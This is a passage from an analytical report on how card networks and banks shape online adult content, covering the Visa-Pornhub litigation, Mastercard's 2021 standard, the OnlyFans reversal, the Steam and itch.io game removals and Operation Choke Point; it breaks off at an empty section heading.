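On 9 July 2026 Hsu let the main trafficking claim against Visa go ahead on the basis of preferential treatment, writing that Visa had "singled out a particular merchant" and advised it on how to avoid regulators' attention. He also let a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law proceed, and rejected Visa's argument that the plaintiffs could not sue because the company had not directly caused their injuries.

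Reports of this order differ on whether the conspiracy claim against Visa survived, probably because the complaint contains two such claims, one under the federal trafficking statute and one under California common law. Payments Dive reported that Hsu had permanently dismissed the civil conspiracy claim. The Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026) reported that the conspiracy claim survived, and McGrady (2026), in *Court*, an article for the adult-industry site AVN, quotes Hsu's finding that the new allegation "sufficiently demonstrates conspiracy". The two claims appear as separate counts in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which Hsu signed in the same case eleven days later. The federal claim survived against Visa and the Californian one did not.

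That later order concerned Colbeck, a hedge fund that had led two groups that lent to MindGeek, in 2011 and 2013. The plaintiffs said that the lenders charged more than 20% interest because few others would finance the company, and that their due diligence had revealed the illegal videos. Hsu dismissed the claims for good. The plaintiffs had not identified any report or message from which Colbeck would have learned of a scheme to profit from abuse. Its loan contracts prohibited unlawful conduct, and it earned fixed interest, not a share of profits. It had stopped lending in 2018, before PayPal left and Kristof wrote. Hsu added that the traffickers in the case were the people who uploaded the videos, and that Colbeck had no relationship with them.

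Visa did not deal with the uploaders either. By Hsu's reasoning, a financial firm's distance from the crime does not protect the firm if it knew what was happening and gave its customer special help, though knowledge alone is probably not enough.

On 22 July Hsu refused Visa's request to penalise the plaintiffs' lawyers for allegedly baseless accusations. Both sides then asked him to give Visa until 8 September to answer the complaint. By early December 2026 the court had apparently made no further ruling on Visa, which is also a defendant in 14 related cases.

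Pornhub's owners have agreed to pay $120 million to settle separate class actions in California and Alabama. Law360's *Pornhub To Pay $120M To End Child Abuse Content Cases*, from August 2026, reports that the settlement also includes extensive policy changes. A federal judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 6 November, but it does not end the Fleites case.

### Should a payment network answer for its sellers?

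Visa argues that it is the wrong defendant. It says that it neither hosts nor sees the videos, that it cannot investigate each of the billions of payments it handles every year, and that vouching for merchants is the acquirers' job. American Banker quotes the company's warning that plaintiffs could use the same theory to sue over injuries from guns, prescription drugs, tobacco, soda and furs, because somebody had paid with a Visa card at some point.

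Carney replied that nobody was asking Visa to police individual payments, only to stop supplying a merchant that it allegedly knew to be committing crimes, which he said was "not a tall order". His answer deals well with the point about billions of payments. Visa could not have known what was in a particular video, but it had plenty of information about Pornhub as a business from PayPal's departure, the campaigners' letters and its own reviews. Its rules for high-risk sellers depend on a network being able to judge a business without watching everything it sells.

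The comparison with guns and tobacco is harder to answer. Almost any large seller has some illegal sales, and a card network will learn about some of them from the news. If knowing about illegal sales and continuing to process payments were enough, Visa could be liable over every marketplace with a counterfeit problem, and it would have to decide how much illegality is too much. Carney's phrase "known alleged criminal entity" fits a wholly criminal business much better than a site with millions of lawful videos and many thousands of abusive ones. The argument that Visa shares responsibility is therefore strongest when a merchant knows about abusive material and makes money from it anyway.

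Hsu's test avoids some of this by requiring special help, but it could discourage networks from advising merchants. Suppose a bank's compliance officer asks a site to remove the word "teen" from its titles. The request might be an attempt to stop the site from attracting illegal videos, or it might only make them harder to notice. If a court could later read such a message as evidence of conspiracy, lawyers would advise the officer to say as little as possible. A network would be safer keeping its distance or leaving without explanation than telling a merchant what to fix. Clear instructions to delete illegal material should still be safe, since they are evidence against any intention to help, but a merchant that wants to comply needs more advice than that.

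As with Backpage, the small sums at stake would also give a network a reason to leave. Aylo's sites have earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but a network's usual 0.2% on $500 million is $1 million, perhaps less than Visa has spent on this lawsuit in a year. The small sums also make the alleged motive a little puzzling, because MindGeek's volume was worth much more to its acquirers than to Visa. However, Visa may have earned extra fees, and the plaintiffs say that member banks were involved.

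A firm that leaves loses only that $1 million, because no performer or viewer can sue it for leaving. The Riverfront Times article makes a similar point on behalf of independent performers. It says Visa should answer for any help it gave MindGeek, but predicts that the ruling will give payment firms one more reason to avoid adult content altogether, including from people whose work is legal and who have proved their age. Nobody has yet shown that banks have closed more accounts since July.

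### What changed on Pornhub

The clearest result is that Pornhub now knows more about who uploads its videos. Kenner describes the case of Tina, whose abusive ex-boyfriend coerced her into making sexual videos, then posted images of her more than 100 times in 2019 through accounts in her name that showed her address and employer. Verifying uploaders' identities would have made this much harder.

Pressure over payments seems to have mattered more than the complaints of victims. Fleites had waited weeks for Pornhub to remove one video. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Pornhub to pay $5 million, implement new safeguards in child-exploitation case*, the FTC and Utah allege that the company began limited audits only in 2020, after pressure from card processors and damaging press reports. The processors' pressure and the press reports came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed.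 Pornhub had already restricted uploads before Visa and Mastercard left, so the column and the threat of losing payments were enough for that step. The much larger purge came after they left.

It is less clear how much abuse remains. The FTC alleged in September 2025 that Pornhub's operators had done little to block tens of thousands of illegal videos and photos. To settle the case, the operators agreed to set up a prevention programme and pay Utah $5 million. According to Kenner, Aylo's own reports show that potentially abusive material still gets through. An increase in reports would not prove that abuse had increased, since a company that checks more carefully will find more. Identity checks show who posted a video, but not whether everyone in it consented. An outside audit of a random sample of videos from before and after December 2020 would be better evidence than any of these figures,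 but no one seems to have done one, and Pornhub has deleted most of the earlier material.

The loss of card payments did not drive away Pornhub's audience. In November 2024, the site averaged 930 million visitors a month and was the seventh most visited website in the world, ahead of Amazon, according to the Deseret News' *Utah crackdown on porn industry sets precedent for accountability* (2025). Viewers of free videos had never needed a card. A site that depended on subscriptions would have suffered far more, so Pornhub's survival is weak evidence of how the same refusal would affect a smaller business that charges every customer.

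There is hardly any evidence about performers' incomes. Performers who sold videos or subscriptions through Pornhub must have lost sales when Visa and Mastercard left, unless buyers switched to another way of paying. Some may have made up the loss on other platforms that still took cards. The removal of millions of videos, many of them probably pirated, may also have helped performers who sold their own work. Nobody appears to have measured either effect, and there is no survey like the one that followed FOSTA.

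No agency seems to have tracked whether the videos Pornhub deleted moved to less moderated sites, as the GAO tracked Backpage's advertisers. Individual cases suggest that some of the videos are still in circulation. Fleites said in her original complaint, filed six months after the purge, that the videos of her were still spreading on other pornography sites. MindGeek told Fortune that it used digital fingerprints to stop people from reposting banned videos on its services, but those fingerprints do not stop copies on sites that do not check for them.

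## Mastercard's adult-content standard and the OnlyFans reversal

On 14 April 2021, four months after leaving Pornhub in December 2020, Mastercard announced its first detailed requirements for pornography sites, which applied to every online seller of adult content. In the announcement, *Protecting our network, protecting you*, Verdeschi (2021) wrote that anyone with a smartphone and Wi-Fi could now upload a video, and that banks would have to certify that adult sites controlled what people posted. Mastercard sent the rule to the banks as bulletin AN 5196, and it took effect on 15 October 2021.

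### What a site must do

The standard is strictest for sites where other people "upload or generate content", a phrase that later mattered to AI image sites. Such a site must sign a written agreement with each uploader and check the uploader's government identity document, including whether it belongs to the person presenting it. The uploader must verify the age and identity of everyone who appears in the material and keep each person's written consent to being shown, to public distribution and, if the site allows downloads, to downloads.

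Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires sites to review "all uploaded content" before publication. Sites that offer live video must also be able to monitor streams in real time and cut them off. Both requirements match the 2021 wording that AdultBizLaw's *Mastercard's New Rules* (2021) reproduced for site owners, although Mastercard has since announced revisions to the wider registration programme.

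Once material is online, the site must resolve complaints within seven business days and remove illegal content immediately. Anyone shown in a video can also appeal for its removal, and the site must take the video down unless it can establish that the person consented. If the site disputes a claim that consent was legally void, it must let a neutral body decide, at the site's expense.

The site sends its acquirer a monthly report listing all flagged content, all complaints and what the site did about them. Mastercard can ask the acquirer for these reports, and can also ask for a login that gives access to everything behind the site's paywall for up to seven days.

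Mastercard's standard also bars sites from marketing their content, or allowing search terms, in a way that would "give the impression" of child exploitation or nonconsensual acts. Proof that the performers were consenting adults is no defence, because the rule concerns what a customer might think the site is selling.

### How the rule reaches a performer

Mastercard makes the acquirer responsible for a site's compliance. By registering a site, the acquirer certifies that it meets every requirement and has effective controls. Mastercard can penalize an acquirer for an incorrect certification, so the acquirer demands compliance from the site, and the site demands documents from its performers. Each firm in the chain has to guess how strictly the firm above it will interpret the rule.

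The guesses tend to be cautious. The standard formally covers material made or uploaded after 15 October 2021, but performers reported that sites also removed older work.

Visa later issued its own requirements for uploaded adult content. According to Melon Farmers, a British website that follows censorship, Visa's requirements were so close to Mastercard's that a site that met one set should have little trouble with the other. Visa now requires sites to keep records proving that everyone shown is an adult who agreed to take part. It gives sites five business days to resolve a complaint, two fewer than Mastercard, and requires them to obey the law in both the buyer's and the seller's country. A site that takes both cards must follow the stricter rule on each point.

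Visa has also increased its supervision. Its 2023 guide had acquirers vouch for their high-risk sellers every year, and a later Visa document describes a quarterly certification. The payment processor Segpay reports in *Visa's VIRP Puts Merchants in the Spotlight* that the registration fee rose from $500 to $950, and that Visa added a fee of 0.1% plus ten cents per payment in the United States. That is 11 cents on a $10 subscription, nearly four times Mastercard's new fee.

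Visa prohibits payments for content "depicting nonconsensual sexual behavior", but its public statement leaves open how to treat staged scenes that imitate such behaviour. The monitoring firm LegitScript, which applies Visa's rules for its clients, the acquirers and processors, has had to decide. According to Feebeck (2026), *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates*, LegitScript reports an elevated risk if a site carries such scenes, and its client can ask the site to delete them. If the site mainly sells such scenes, LegitScript reports it as noncompliant.

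### Six days in August

OnlyFans was the largest business that the new standard would affect. Subscribers to the London-based site pay creators for photographs, videos and messages, and the company keeps 20%. By August 2021 it had about 130 million users. Tim Stokely, its founder and chief executive, said it paid more than $300 million a month to over a million creators. If that was 80% of sales, the company's share was about $75 million a month.

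On 19 August OnlyFans announced that it would ban sexually explicit content from 1 October but still permit nudity. It attributed the change to demands from its banks and payment companies. Stokely then told the Financial Times that "the short answer is banks", in an interview The Irish Times republished as *OnlyFans founder blames banks for porn ban*. On 25 August the company suspended the ban. It said it had "secured assurances necessary to support our diverse creator community", according to DW's *OnlyFans reverses ban on explicit content* (2021), but did not explain what the assurances were or who had given them.

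Creators had already lost customers. *‘Just us who got hurt’* (Harder, 2021), written by a sex worker who used OnlyFans herself, describes a woman called Juliet who had about 100 subscribers paying $9.99 a month. Some of them closed their accounts after the announcement, and Juliet considered going back to meeting clients in person. Others noticed that OnlyFans had "suspended" the ban rather than cancelled it.

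### Who caused the ban?

Stokely complained about three banks. Metro Bank had closed the company's account at short notice in 2019, two years before the ban. He accused JPMorgan Chase of closing the accounts of sex workers and of businesses that supported them. Only his complaint about Bank of New York Mellon concerned the company's current payments. He said the bank, which passed transfers between OnlyFans' bank and the creators' banks, had "flagged and rejected" every wire connected to the site. All three banks declined to comment.

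These were payments out to creators, while the card networks' rules govern payments in from subscribers. A site can comply fully with Visa's and Mastercard's rules and still be unable to pay its creators because a bank with which it has no account refuses to pass the money along. If Stokely was right, OnlyFans had met a chokepoint that does not exist in an ordinary card payment. The block cannot have been complete, since the company was still paying out about $10 million a day, but rerouting so many transfers would have been expensive and unreliable.

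Many people instead blamed Mastercard's new standard, partly because the Financial Times interview gave 1 October as the start of both the ban and Mastercard's rule, although the rule began two weeks later. Stokely said that OnlyFans already complied and that the rule "had no bearing on the decision". Mastercard also denied involvement and said that OnlyFans had made the decision on its own, according to PaymentsJournal's *How Banks and Payment Processors Shape High-Risk Industries*.

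Neither denial is strong evidence. OnlyFans depended on Mastercard for its income and had good reason not to offend it, and Stokely would not name the banks he was still using because he hoped to improve relations with them. Later events are better evidence. Mastercard's standard took effect on 15 October as planned, and OnlyFans went on selling explicit material to cardholders, so the rule did not require a ban. It might still have made the company's banks more nervous, or added to costs that made a ban look attractive.

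Investors may also have influenced the ban. Time magazine reported that OnlyFans was struggling to raise outside money because venture capitalists disliked its association with pornography. Fortune (2021) reported that the company had told investors in June about growth plans that involved no sexual content, and two days before the ban it launched a video service without any. Leonid Radvinsky, the majority owner, wanted to sell part of his stake. Stokely rejected this explanation. It also has an obvious weakness, because a ban that drove away the creators who earned most of the $75 million a month would have left much less to sell. Still, both investors' and banks' dislike of pornography could easily have pushed OnlyFans toward the ban.

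OnlyFans also faced political pressure. On 10 August Ann Wagner, a Republican congresswoman from Missouri, and 101 colleagues asked the Justice Department to investigate child abuse material on the site, according to her office's *Congresswoman Ann Wagner Leads Bipartisan Coalition Calling for DOJ to Investigate OnlyFans* (2021). The BBC had also obtained internal documents that instructed moderators to give repeated warnings to accounts that posted illegal content and to be more lenient with successful accounts, according to an article republished by MyJoyOnline. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, argued that this scrutiny probably explained the banks' caution. Stokely partly agreed, saying that banks read the same media as everyone else.

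Wagner wrote to prosecutors, whereas Sheriff Dart had written to the card networks, and nobody appears to have produced a letter from an official to OnlyFans' banks. Fox Business' *Top Republican demands Treasury probe OnlyFans 'assurances' from financial institutions* reports that when the ban was lifted, Wagner wrote to the Treasury's financial-crimes office that she was "gravely concerned" about the banks' promises. Banks could thus expect questions from Congress for reassuring OnlyFans, but not for rejecting its wires.

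The Backpage emails became public because Backpage sued. OnlyFans did not sue anyone, so no public internal messages show whether a bank issued an ultimatum or the company acted on a general fear of one. OnlyFans executives told the Financial Times that Stokely's public criticism had opened a discussion with the banks, while Fortune (2021) reported that many creators suspected the company reversed course because they and their subscribers had begun to leave for competitors. Both accounts fit a reversal within six days. The evidence rules out a legal obligation to ban pornography, since no law had changed, and a requirement in Mastercard's standard, but it doesn't show how much responsibility the banks and the company each bear.

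OnlyFans now proposes to provide financial services itself. *How OnlyFans plans to expand into financial services—and go public* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that the company believes it knows its creators well enough to offer them banking products that mainstream firms will not.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

Sex workers opposed Mastercard's standard before it took effect. In early September, Dawson (2021) reported in *OnlyFans ban* that more than 2,000 people had signed an open letter asking the company to suspend it. In *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023), dated 30 August, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the collective Hacking//Hustling asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company. They were acting on behalf of a coalition that included the EFF and the Woodhull Freedom Foundation.

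American law lets the commission act against a business practice as "unfair" if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The ACLU argued that performers count as consumers because they pay for Mastercard's services through the fees on their sales. It said they lost income and could not avoid the loss because nearly every site accepts Mastercard, and that Mastercard had published no evidence of any benefit. The ACLU also objected that Mastercard sold its own identity-checking service and so might profit from a rule that made such checks compulsory.

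The figures on harm come mainly from a survey of 105 online creators that the researcher Valerie Webber published in 2022. Of these, 90% reported at least one harm from the policy, such as a closed account, deleted material or an interrupted payment, and 78% said the policy had affected their ability to make ends meet. The ACLU also cited a 2023 survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, in which more than 60% of respondents reported losing a bank account or another financial tool because of their work.

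Webber's survey is good evidence of the kinds of trouble creators had, but weak evidence of how common they were. The sample was small, creators who had suffered were probably more likely to answer, and respondents judged for themselves which losses were due to Mastercard. One respondent, quoted by the ACLU, lost half her subscribers "when OnlyFans announced their removal of adult content". Mastercard's standard may have had little to do with that announcement. The Free Speech Coalition's figure covers financial exclusion in general, and PayPal and the banks had been closing adult-industry accounts for years.

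The argument that performers could not avoid the rule is much stronger. Mastercard has only about 22% of the American card market by the ACLU's figure, but a site that stopped accepting it would still face nearly the same requirements from Visa. An acquirer that drops a site for breaking Mastercard's rules may also have to put it on the MATCH list.

The commission has apparently never announced any action on the complaint. It does not usually disclose its investigations, so it may have looked into the matter without saying so.

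### The networks' answer

Mastercard and Visa both say they only want to keep illegal material off their systems. Mastercard (2022) said the standard requires controls to "monitor, block and remove unlawful content". During a later dispute over video games, it said more broadly that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network" (*Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content*, 2025). Visa says that it "does not moderate content sold by merchants" and that its policy is to process any legal transaction.

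This description fits the rules on identity and consent, since a site cannot tell from a video whether the person in it agreed to publication, and documents are the obvious way to find out. It fits the other rules poorly. Mastercard repeatedly prohibits content that is illegal "or otherwise violates the Standards", and the quoted words would be unnecessary if the standards covered only illegal content. A site can lose card payments over a title that suggests a scene between consenting adults is nonconsensual, even though the title may be lawful.

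The duty to review everything also covers lawful material, and it burdens small sites most. If a site received 1,000 ten-minute clips a day, watching them all would take 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts, and would cost about $1.2 million a year at $20 an hour. OnlyFans had nearly 1,000 people involved in moderation. The ACLU argues that smaller sites must rely on automated tools, which cannot reliably tell erotic content from illegal content. Among the platforms harmed, it names AVN Stars, a rival that stopped paying creators in January 2022. AVN Stars blamed discrimination by banks, so banks may have contributed more to its closure than the cost of review did.

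### A regulation without a legislature

Mastercard's standard works like a government regulation, although a private company wrote it. It specifies deadlines, documents and appeals, and it applies wherever Mastercard's cards do. Federal law already required American producers of pornography to keep records of performers' ages, but it did not require them to have someone else review every video before publication. An American agency that wanted such a rule would normally have to publish a draft, take public comments, explain its reasons and defend them in court. Mastercard announced a finished rule and gave banks six months to comply. Verdeschi listed Interpol, Europol and several child-protection organisations among the company's partners, but no performers. The ACLU says that Mastercard did not engage with performers when it wrote the policy.

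Public consultation would not have removed the incentive to delete too much. Cole (2026), in *UK Sex Workers Wake Up to Sites Purging Their Content*, reports that after a British ban on some pornography, clip sites took down work that its makers did not believe was illegal. Yet those makers could at least read the law, lobby the politicians who passed it and ask a court what it meant, none of which is possible for performers who lose a video under Mastercard's standard.

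The standard's appeal procedure serves only people who want a video removed. The site must respond to them by a deadline, check for consent and, in some disputes, pay for a neutral decision. Before 2021, most victims had no comparable protections. The standard gives a performer whose lawful video is removed no right to a reason or a review. Mastercard could have given performers a similar right at little cost to itself, because the sites would have paid for it.

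Mastercard could also show whether the rule works. It is entitled to see each adult site's monthly list of flagged content and complaints. Publishing annual totals from those lists, with the number of videos that sites removed for lack of consent and the number they removed by mistake, would help answer the ACLU's main objection. As of the 2023 complaint, Mastercard had published no information about the effects of its policy. Visa reports that acquirers' corrections and terminations of noncompliant sellers rose fivefold between 2020 and 2024, but that figure covers every industry and measures enforcement rather than abuse.

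## Steam and itch.io remove adult games

In July 2025, payment firms pressed the game stores Steam and itch.io to drop titles. Steam, owned by Valve, is the dominant store for PC games, and itch.io is a small marketplace where independent developers upload their own work. Mastercard's 2021 standard for pornography sites is mostly about checking the age and consent of the people on screen. Video games usually show only drawn or computer-generated characters, so the argument was about what fiction may depict.

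### The campaign

The controversy began with No Mercy, a game whose story involved rape and incest. According to 404 Media's *New Rape and Incest Game Tests the Limits of Steam's Sex Policy*, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, called it "deeply worrying" and demanded that Valve take it down. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, also demanded its removal. The game's developers withdrew it from Steam in April 2025, and itch.io banned it the same month.

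Collective Shout said it had found "hundreds" of games similar to No Mercy, many of them too distressing to show in public. The Independent reports that the group turned to payment companies in May, after Steam had allegedly ignored it. On 10 or 11 July (accounts differ), the group published an open letter asking the companies to suspend all payments on Steam and itch.io until the stores changed. QBurgh's *Thousands of games have been censored from major platforms* reports that supporters emailed the companies at the same time.

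Collective Shout argued that these games turn sexual violence against women into entertainment, and that a firm which takes a fee on each sale profits from it. It asked the payment companies how this fitted their stated values. It also had a good argument that it was only asking Mastercard to apply its existing rules, which already barred sellers from selling images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour.

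The evidence for the number of games was weaker. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* found that the figure of "hundreds" came from tags that users had attached to games. The organisations that co-signed the letter did not answer when 404 Media asked whether they had checked the claim. A tag for sexual violence might mark a game that invites players to enjoy an assault, or a game about surviving one, and the letter did not make clear which kind should be removed. The Independent noticed that the letter objected sometimes to games that "endorsed" sexual violence and sometimes to games that "featured" it, a standard that would also cover a good deal of serious fiction.

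### What the two stores did

On 15 or 16 July Valve added a rule barring developers from publishing content on Steam that may violate the standards of its payment processors, or of the card networks and banks behind them. The rule singled out certain kinds of adult content without saying which. Valve then removed some games, explaining that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying other titles, and offered the developers credits towards listing another game. 404 Media, which reported these details in *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*, asked Valve where developers could read the processors' standards and got no answer. SteamDB, which tracks Steam's listings, showed many adult games disappearing within a day. Valve has apparently never published the number of games it removed.

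On 23 July itch.io "deindexed" all its adult work, so the pages still existed but no longer appeared in search or browsing. Notebookcheck puts the number at more than 20,000 titles, about 1% of the two million pages on itch.io. Aftermath reported that the change came without warning, that the company explained it only hours later, and that many creators lost income.

itch.io explained in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) why it hid all its adult content while it carried out a review. Anyone can publish on the site, and the company did not trust its users' tags enough to decide which games to remove, although Collective Shout had used the same kind of tag to count them. Valve could pick out particular titles because it approves every page before a game goes on sale. itch.io also said that as a small company it had "limited ability to 'push back.'" Losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying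 many of its creators, including those who had never made anything sexual.

The crackdown affected many lawful works. Robert Yang learned from social media that itch.io had hidden Radiator 2, his collection of short games about gay sexuality. The International Game Developers Association, the industry's professional body, said the removals disproportionately harmed people making "legal, consensual, and ethically-developed content", according to GamesRadar+'s *Game industry fires back as certain adult games continue to be delisted*.

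Some removals are harder to attribute to payment pressure. Engadget's *Itch.io starts reindexing free NSFW content* counts Vile: Exhumed, a horror game by the solo developer Cara Cadaver, among the affected games. Valve told her it removed the game for sexual content depicting real people, which Steam had banned years earlier. Payment pressure may have led Valve to enforce its old rules more strictly, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

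A few days after hiding the pages, itch.io published a list of banned themes, which it said came from the card networks' prohibitions. PC Gamer's *Itch.io releases list of the adult content* pointed out that some of the themes were legal and merely unpleasant. The company admitted that many entries "can be argued either way", but preferred a debatable list to none. It also planned to make creators confirm that their work complied with the policies of each processor linked to their account. It permanently removed some pages, though people who had already bought those works could still download them.

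### Rule 5.12.7

The written rule behind the removals was probably Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, "Illegal or Brand-damaging Transactions". The June 2025 edition, then in force, barred sellers from submitting a payment that is illegal, or that "in the sole discretion of the Corporation" may damage Mastercard's goodwill or reflect badly on its trademarks.

Mastercard lists two kinds of sale that break the rule:

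- **Unlawful sales.** The sale has to comply with the law that applies to the buyer, the seller, both banks and Mastercard itself.
- **Offensive products.** Mastercard forbids a product that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". Its examples are images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour, sexual exploitation of a minor, nonconsensual mutilation and bestiality. The sentence ends with "any other material that the Corporation deems unacceptable to sell".

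Mastercard's wording on offensive products resembles the American legal test for obscenity from the Supreme Court case *Miller v. California* (1973). Under that test, a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mastercard's version leaves out the first condition and recognises only artistic value, so a crude game with a serious political point might break its rule without being legally obscene. The closing words also let Mastercard reject a work whatever its merits.

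Besides fining the acquirer, Mastercard can order an audit at the acquirer's expense and add the seller to the MATCH list without waiting for the acquirer to do so.

Mastercard revised the rule after the dispute over games but did not narrow it, and kept the words "sole discretion". In the June 2026 edition, the ban on offensive products covers images "generated by artificial intelligence", and the examples include the unauthorised synthetic depiction of a real person's likeness. This new example clearly covers fake nudes, but it does not mention sex, so a tasteless AI-generated caricature of a politician could also fall under it if Mastercard thought the picture offensive enough.

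### Who decided?

On 1 August 2025 Mastercard denied responsibility, saying that it had "not evaluated any game or required restrictions of any activity" on game sites and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve replied the same day in a statement to GamingOnLinux, saying that Mastercard's concerns had reached it through the processors and their banks. Valve told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to try to distribute games that were legal to distribute. The processors rejected this, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

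Mastercard's first claim and Valve's account can both be literally true. If Mastercard only reminded the banks of the rule and asked what they were doing about Steam, it did not evaluate any game or require any removal. The banks knew what a penalty would cost and could conclude on their own that games had to be removed. Internal messages became public in the Backpage case, but none have here, so nobody outside these companies knows how firmly Mastercard spoke to the banks.

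The claim about lawful purchases is much harder to reconcile with a rule that bans brand-damaging sales as well as illegal ones. The best defence is that Steam sells worldwide and the rule covers sales that are illegal in the buyer's country. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* notes that the removed games were legal in the United States but may have broken laws elsewhere. But Valve can block a game in one country and still sell it in others, and it says the processors were worried about the brand.

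Several other participants also placed responsibility on others. In its statement, itch.io blamed its payment processors, Stripe and PayPal. According to Engadget, Stripe was applying restrictions from banking partners it did not name. Collective Shout said that it had objected to sexual violence and torture, and that itch.io had made its own decision to hide the whole adult catalogue. These statements may all be accurate.

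A developer who thinks Valve removed her game by mistake can write to Valve, but Valve's reason is that a processor objected. She has no contract with the processor, which would in any case point to the bank, and the bank would point to Mastercard. Mastercard has already said publicly that it has not evaluated any game. Only the bank can ask Mastercard for a review, and only of a penalty, so if the bank gives in at the first warning, there is nothing to review. Giving in early is the cheapest course for everyone above her, and it means no one has to decide whether her game broke the rule.

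Fair access rules, which bar financial firms from refusing to serve lawful businesses, may not help a developer whose game is removed, because she is the store's customer, not the bank's.

Valve was in the best position to resist, and its explanation shows why even a large store might not. If the disputed games brought in 0.1% of a store's sales and losing Mastercard would cost it 20%, removing the games would make sense once the store saw more than a one-in-200 chance of losing Mastercard. These numbers are invented, but the real proportions are probably similarly lopsided, so a store may remove games without an explicit order.

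### The backlash

Developers and players directed most of their anger at the payment companies. QBurgh's article argued that private companies were now deciding what people could buy, and that their policy changes affect customers everywhere because they operate globally. The ACLU had made a similar argument for online performers in 2023, and it is in one way stronger for games. Mastercard could justify its checks on pornography sites by the need to protect real people from abuse, but drawn characters need no such protection. Collective Shout would reply that the games harm women generally by shaping what players find normal. Neither the networks nor the stores offered any evidence on this claimed effect before acting.

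The International Game Developers Association suggested Verotel and CCBill, which serve adult businesses, as alternatives to cautious processors. PC Gamer observed that both accept the major cards. So the card networks permit much adult material if a processor will handle it, and some of the caution in July must have come from the processors and their banks. But a developer who moves to CCBill is still subject to Rule 5.12.7.

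Players copied Collective Shout's method by signing a Change.org petition and jamming the card networks' phone lines with complaints. Mastercard issued a statement on 1 August, within about two weeks of Steam's removals, and PC Gamer took it as a sign that the company felt the pressure. The protest drew an explanation from Mastercard but did not change the rule that Valve had complained about. Collective Shout had an easier task because it needed the payment companies to worry about one controversy, while the players needed Mastercard to give up a power it reserves for every kind of sale.

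### What came back

On 31 July itch.io began to return free adult works to its search pages. Leaf Corcoran, the site's founder, said paid works would come back much more slowly (GamingOnLinux, *itch.io to reindex free adult content*, 2025). The difference makes sense, since Mastercard's rule concerns transactions and a free download involves none. The free works had disappeared only because itch.io could not sort its catalogue quickly enough. The site also stopped accepting Stripe payments for adult content and looked for other processors. Stripe said it hoped it might support such content in future.

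Adult games were on sale on itch.io again by late 2026, but some of their makers were earning very little. In November 2026, six sellers led by HentaiWriter wrote in *50%+ OFF 6 GREAT HENTAI GAMES!* that their usual purchases had fallen to about 5% of the earlier level, and that discounted bundles were almost their only way to make money on the site. Their bundle had raised $1,889 from 63 buyers, or about $315 per seller before fees. A larger sale a few weeks earlier, *Halloween Adult Games*, hosted by The Mithril Hourglass, raised $9,304 for about 90 creators, or roughly $103 each. The sellers who reported the 5% figure were trying to attract customers, and they do not say how much of the fall came from lost visibility and how much from lost card payments, but it is the most direct evidence available of what happened to sellers after the news coverage stopped.

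Steam still sells adult games, and its rule on payment processors' standards apparently remains. In September 2026 it began asking Australians to use a credit card to prove they were adults. *Steam Uses Credit Cards For Age Verification In Australia* (Parreno, 2026) traces this to Australia's online-safety law, so the payment firms did not cause it, and notes that other game stores accept easier proof, such as a face scan. Millions of Australians have no credit card, according to *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults* (Plunkett, 2026). They can now be blocked from a lawful game, even a free one.

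### The Japanese cases

Japanese sites had run into the same problem a year earlier. In spring 2024 DLsite, a large seller of independent manga and games, many of them adult, replaced some of its category names with milder ones, but within days it still stopped taking Visa, Mastercard and American Express. Manga Library Z, an archive of out-of-print manga, went offline that November after its payment agents dropped it.

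The archive's founder, the manga artist Ken Akamatsu, is a member of the upper house of Japan's parliament, and he raised the matter with Visa. He said Visa told him that it did not forbid lawful content or demand the removal of particular works. He could ask questions as a legislator but could not compel Visa to produce its correspondence with the banks. In December 2024 Visa's head in Japan, Cietan Kitney, told reporters that it was sometimes necessary to stop card use to protect the brand.

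## Operation Choke Point and the campaign against debanking

No American official is known to have asked for the removals at Steam and itch.io. Twelve years earlier, the US Justice Department's Operation Choke Point aimed to cut fraudulent merchants off from banks, and a bank regulator had published a list of trades for banks to be wary of. Lawful businesses complained that banks were dropping them too. Since August 2025, the federal government has instead pressed banks and payment companies to keep customers they would rather drop.

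### How Operation Choke Point worked

In early 2013, lawyers in the Justice Department's consumer protection branch began to investigate banks and payment processors that moved money for fraudulent merchants. These merchants needed a bank to submit debits to their victims' accounts, and one bank may serve dozens of them. The lawyers reasoned that they could stop more fraud by pursuing the bank than by pursuing each merchant.

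The Justice Department relied on the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989, which lets it demand documents without asking a judge and seek civil penalties for fraud that affects an insured bank. The department argued that a bank could be liable even when the bank affected was itself, because helping swindlers exposed it to losses and lawsuits. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and processors.

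Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina was the first to settle, for $1.2 million, in January 2014. The Justice Department alleged that the bank had let a Texas processor debit about $2.4 billion from consumers' accounts, much of it for illegal payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Four Oaks had earned about $850,000 in fees, or 35 cents on each $1,000. The settlement exceeded those fees, so other banks could see that similar business might lose them money.

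Bankers could also consult a 2011 article by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. It named about 30 kinds of merchant that the FDIC associated with high-risk activity, listing Ponzi schemes alongside pornography, ammunition, tobacco, dating services and coin dealers. A banker who had just heard about the subpoenas could not tell which of these the government objected to, and dropping a coin dealer cost the bank almost nothing.

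In spring 2014 Chase closed the accounts of several adult performers without explanation. The EFF could not tell whether the cause was government pressure, the bank's own judgment or both.

### What the reviews found

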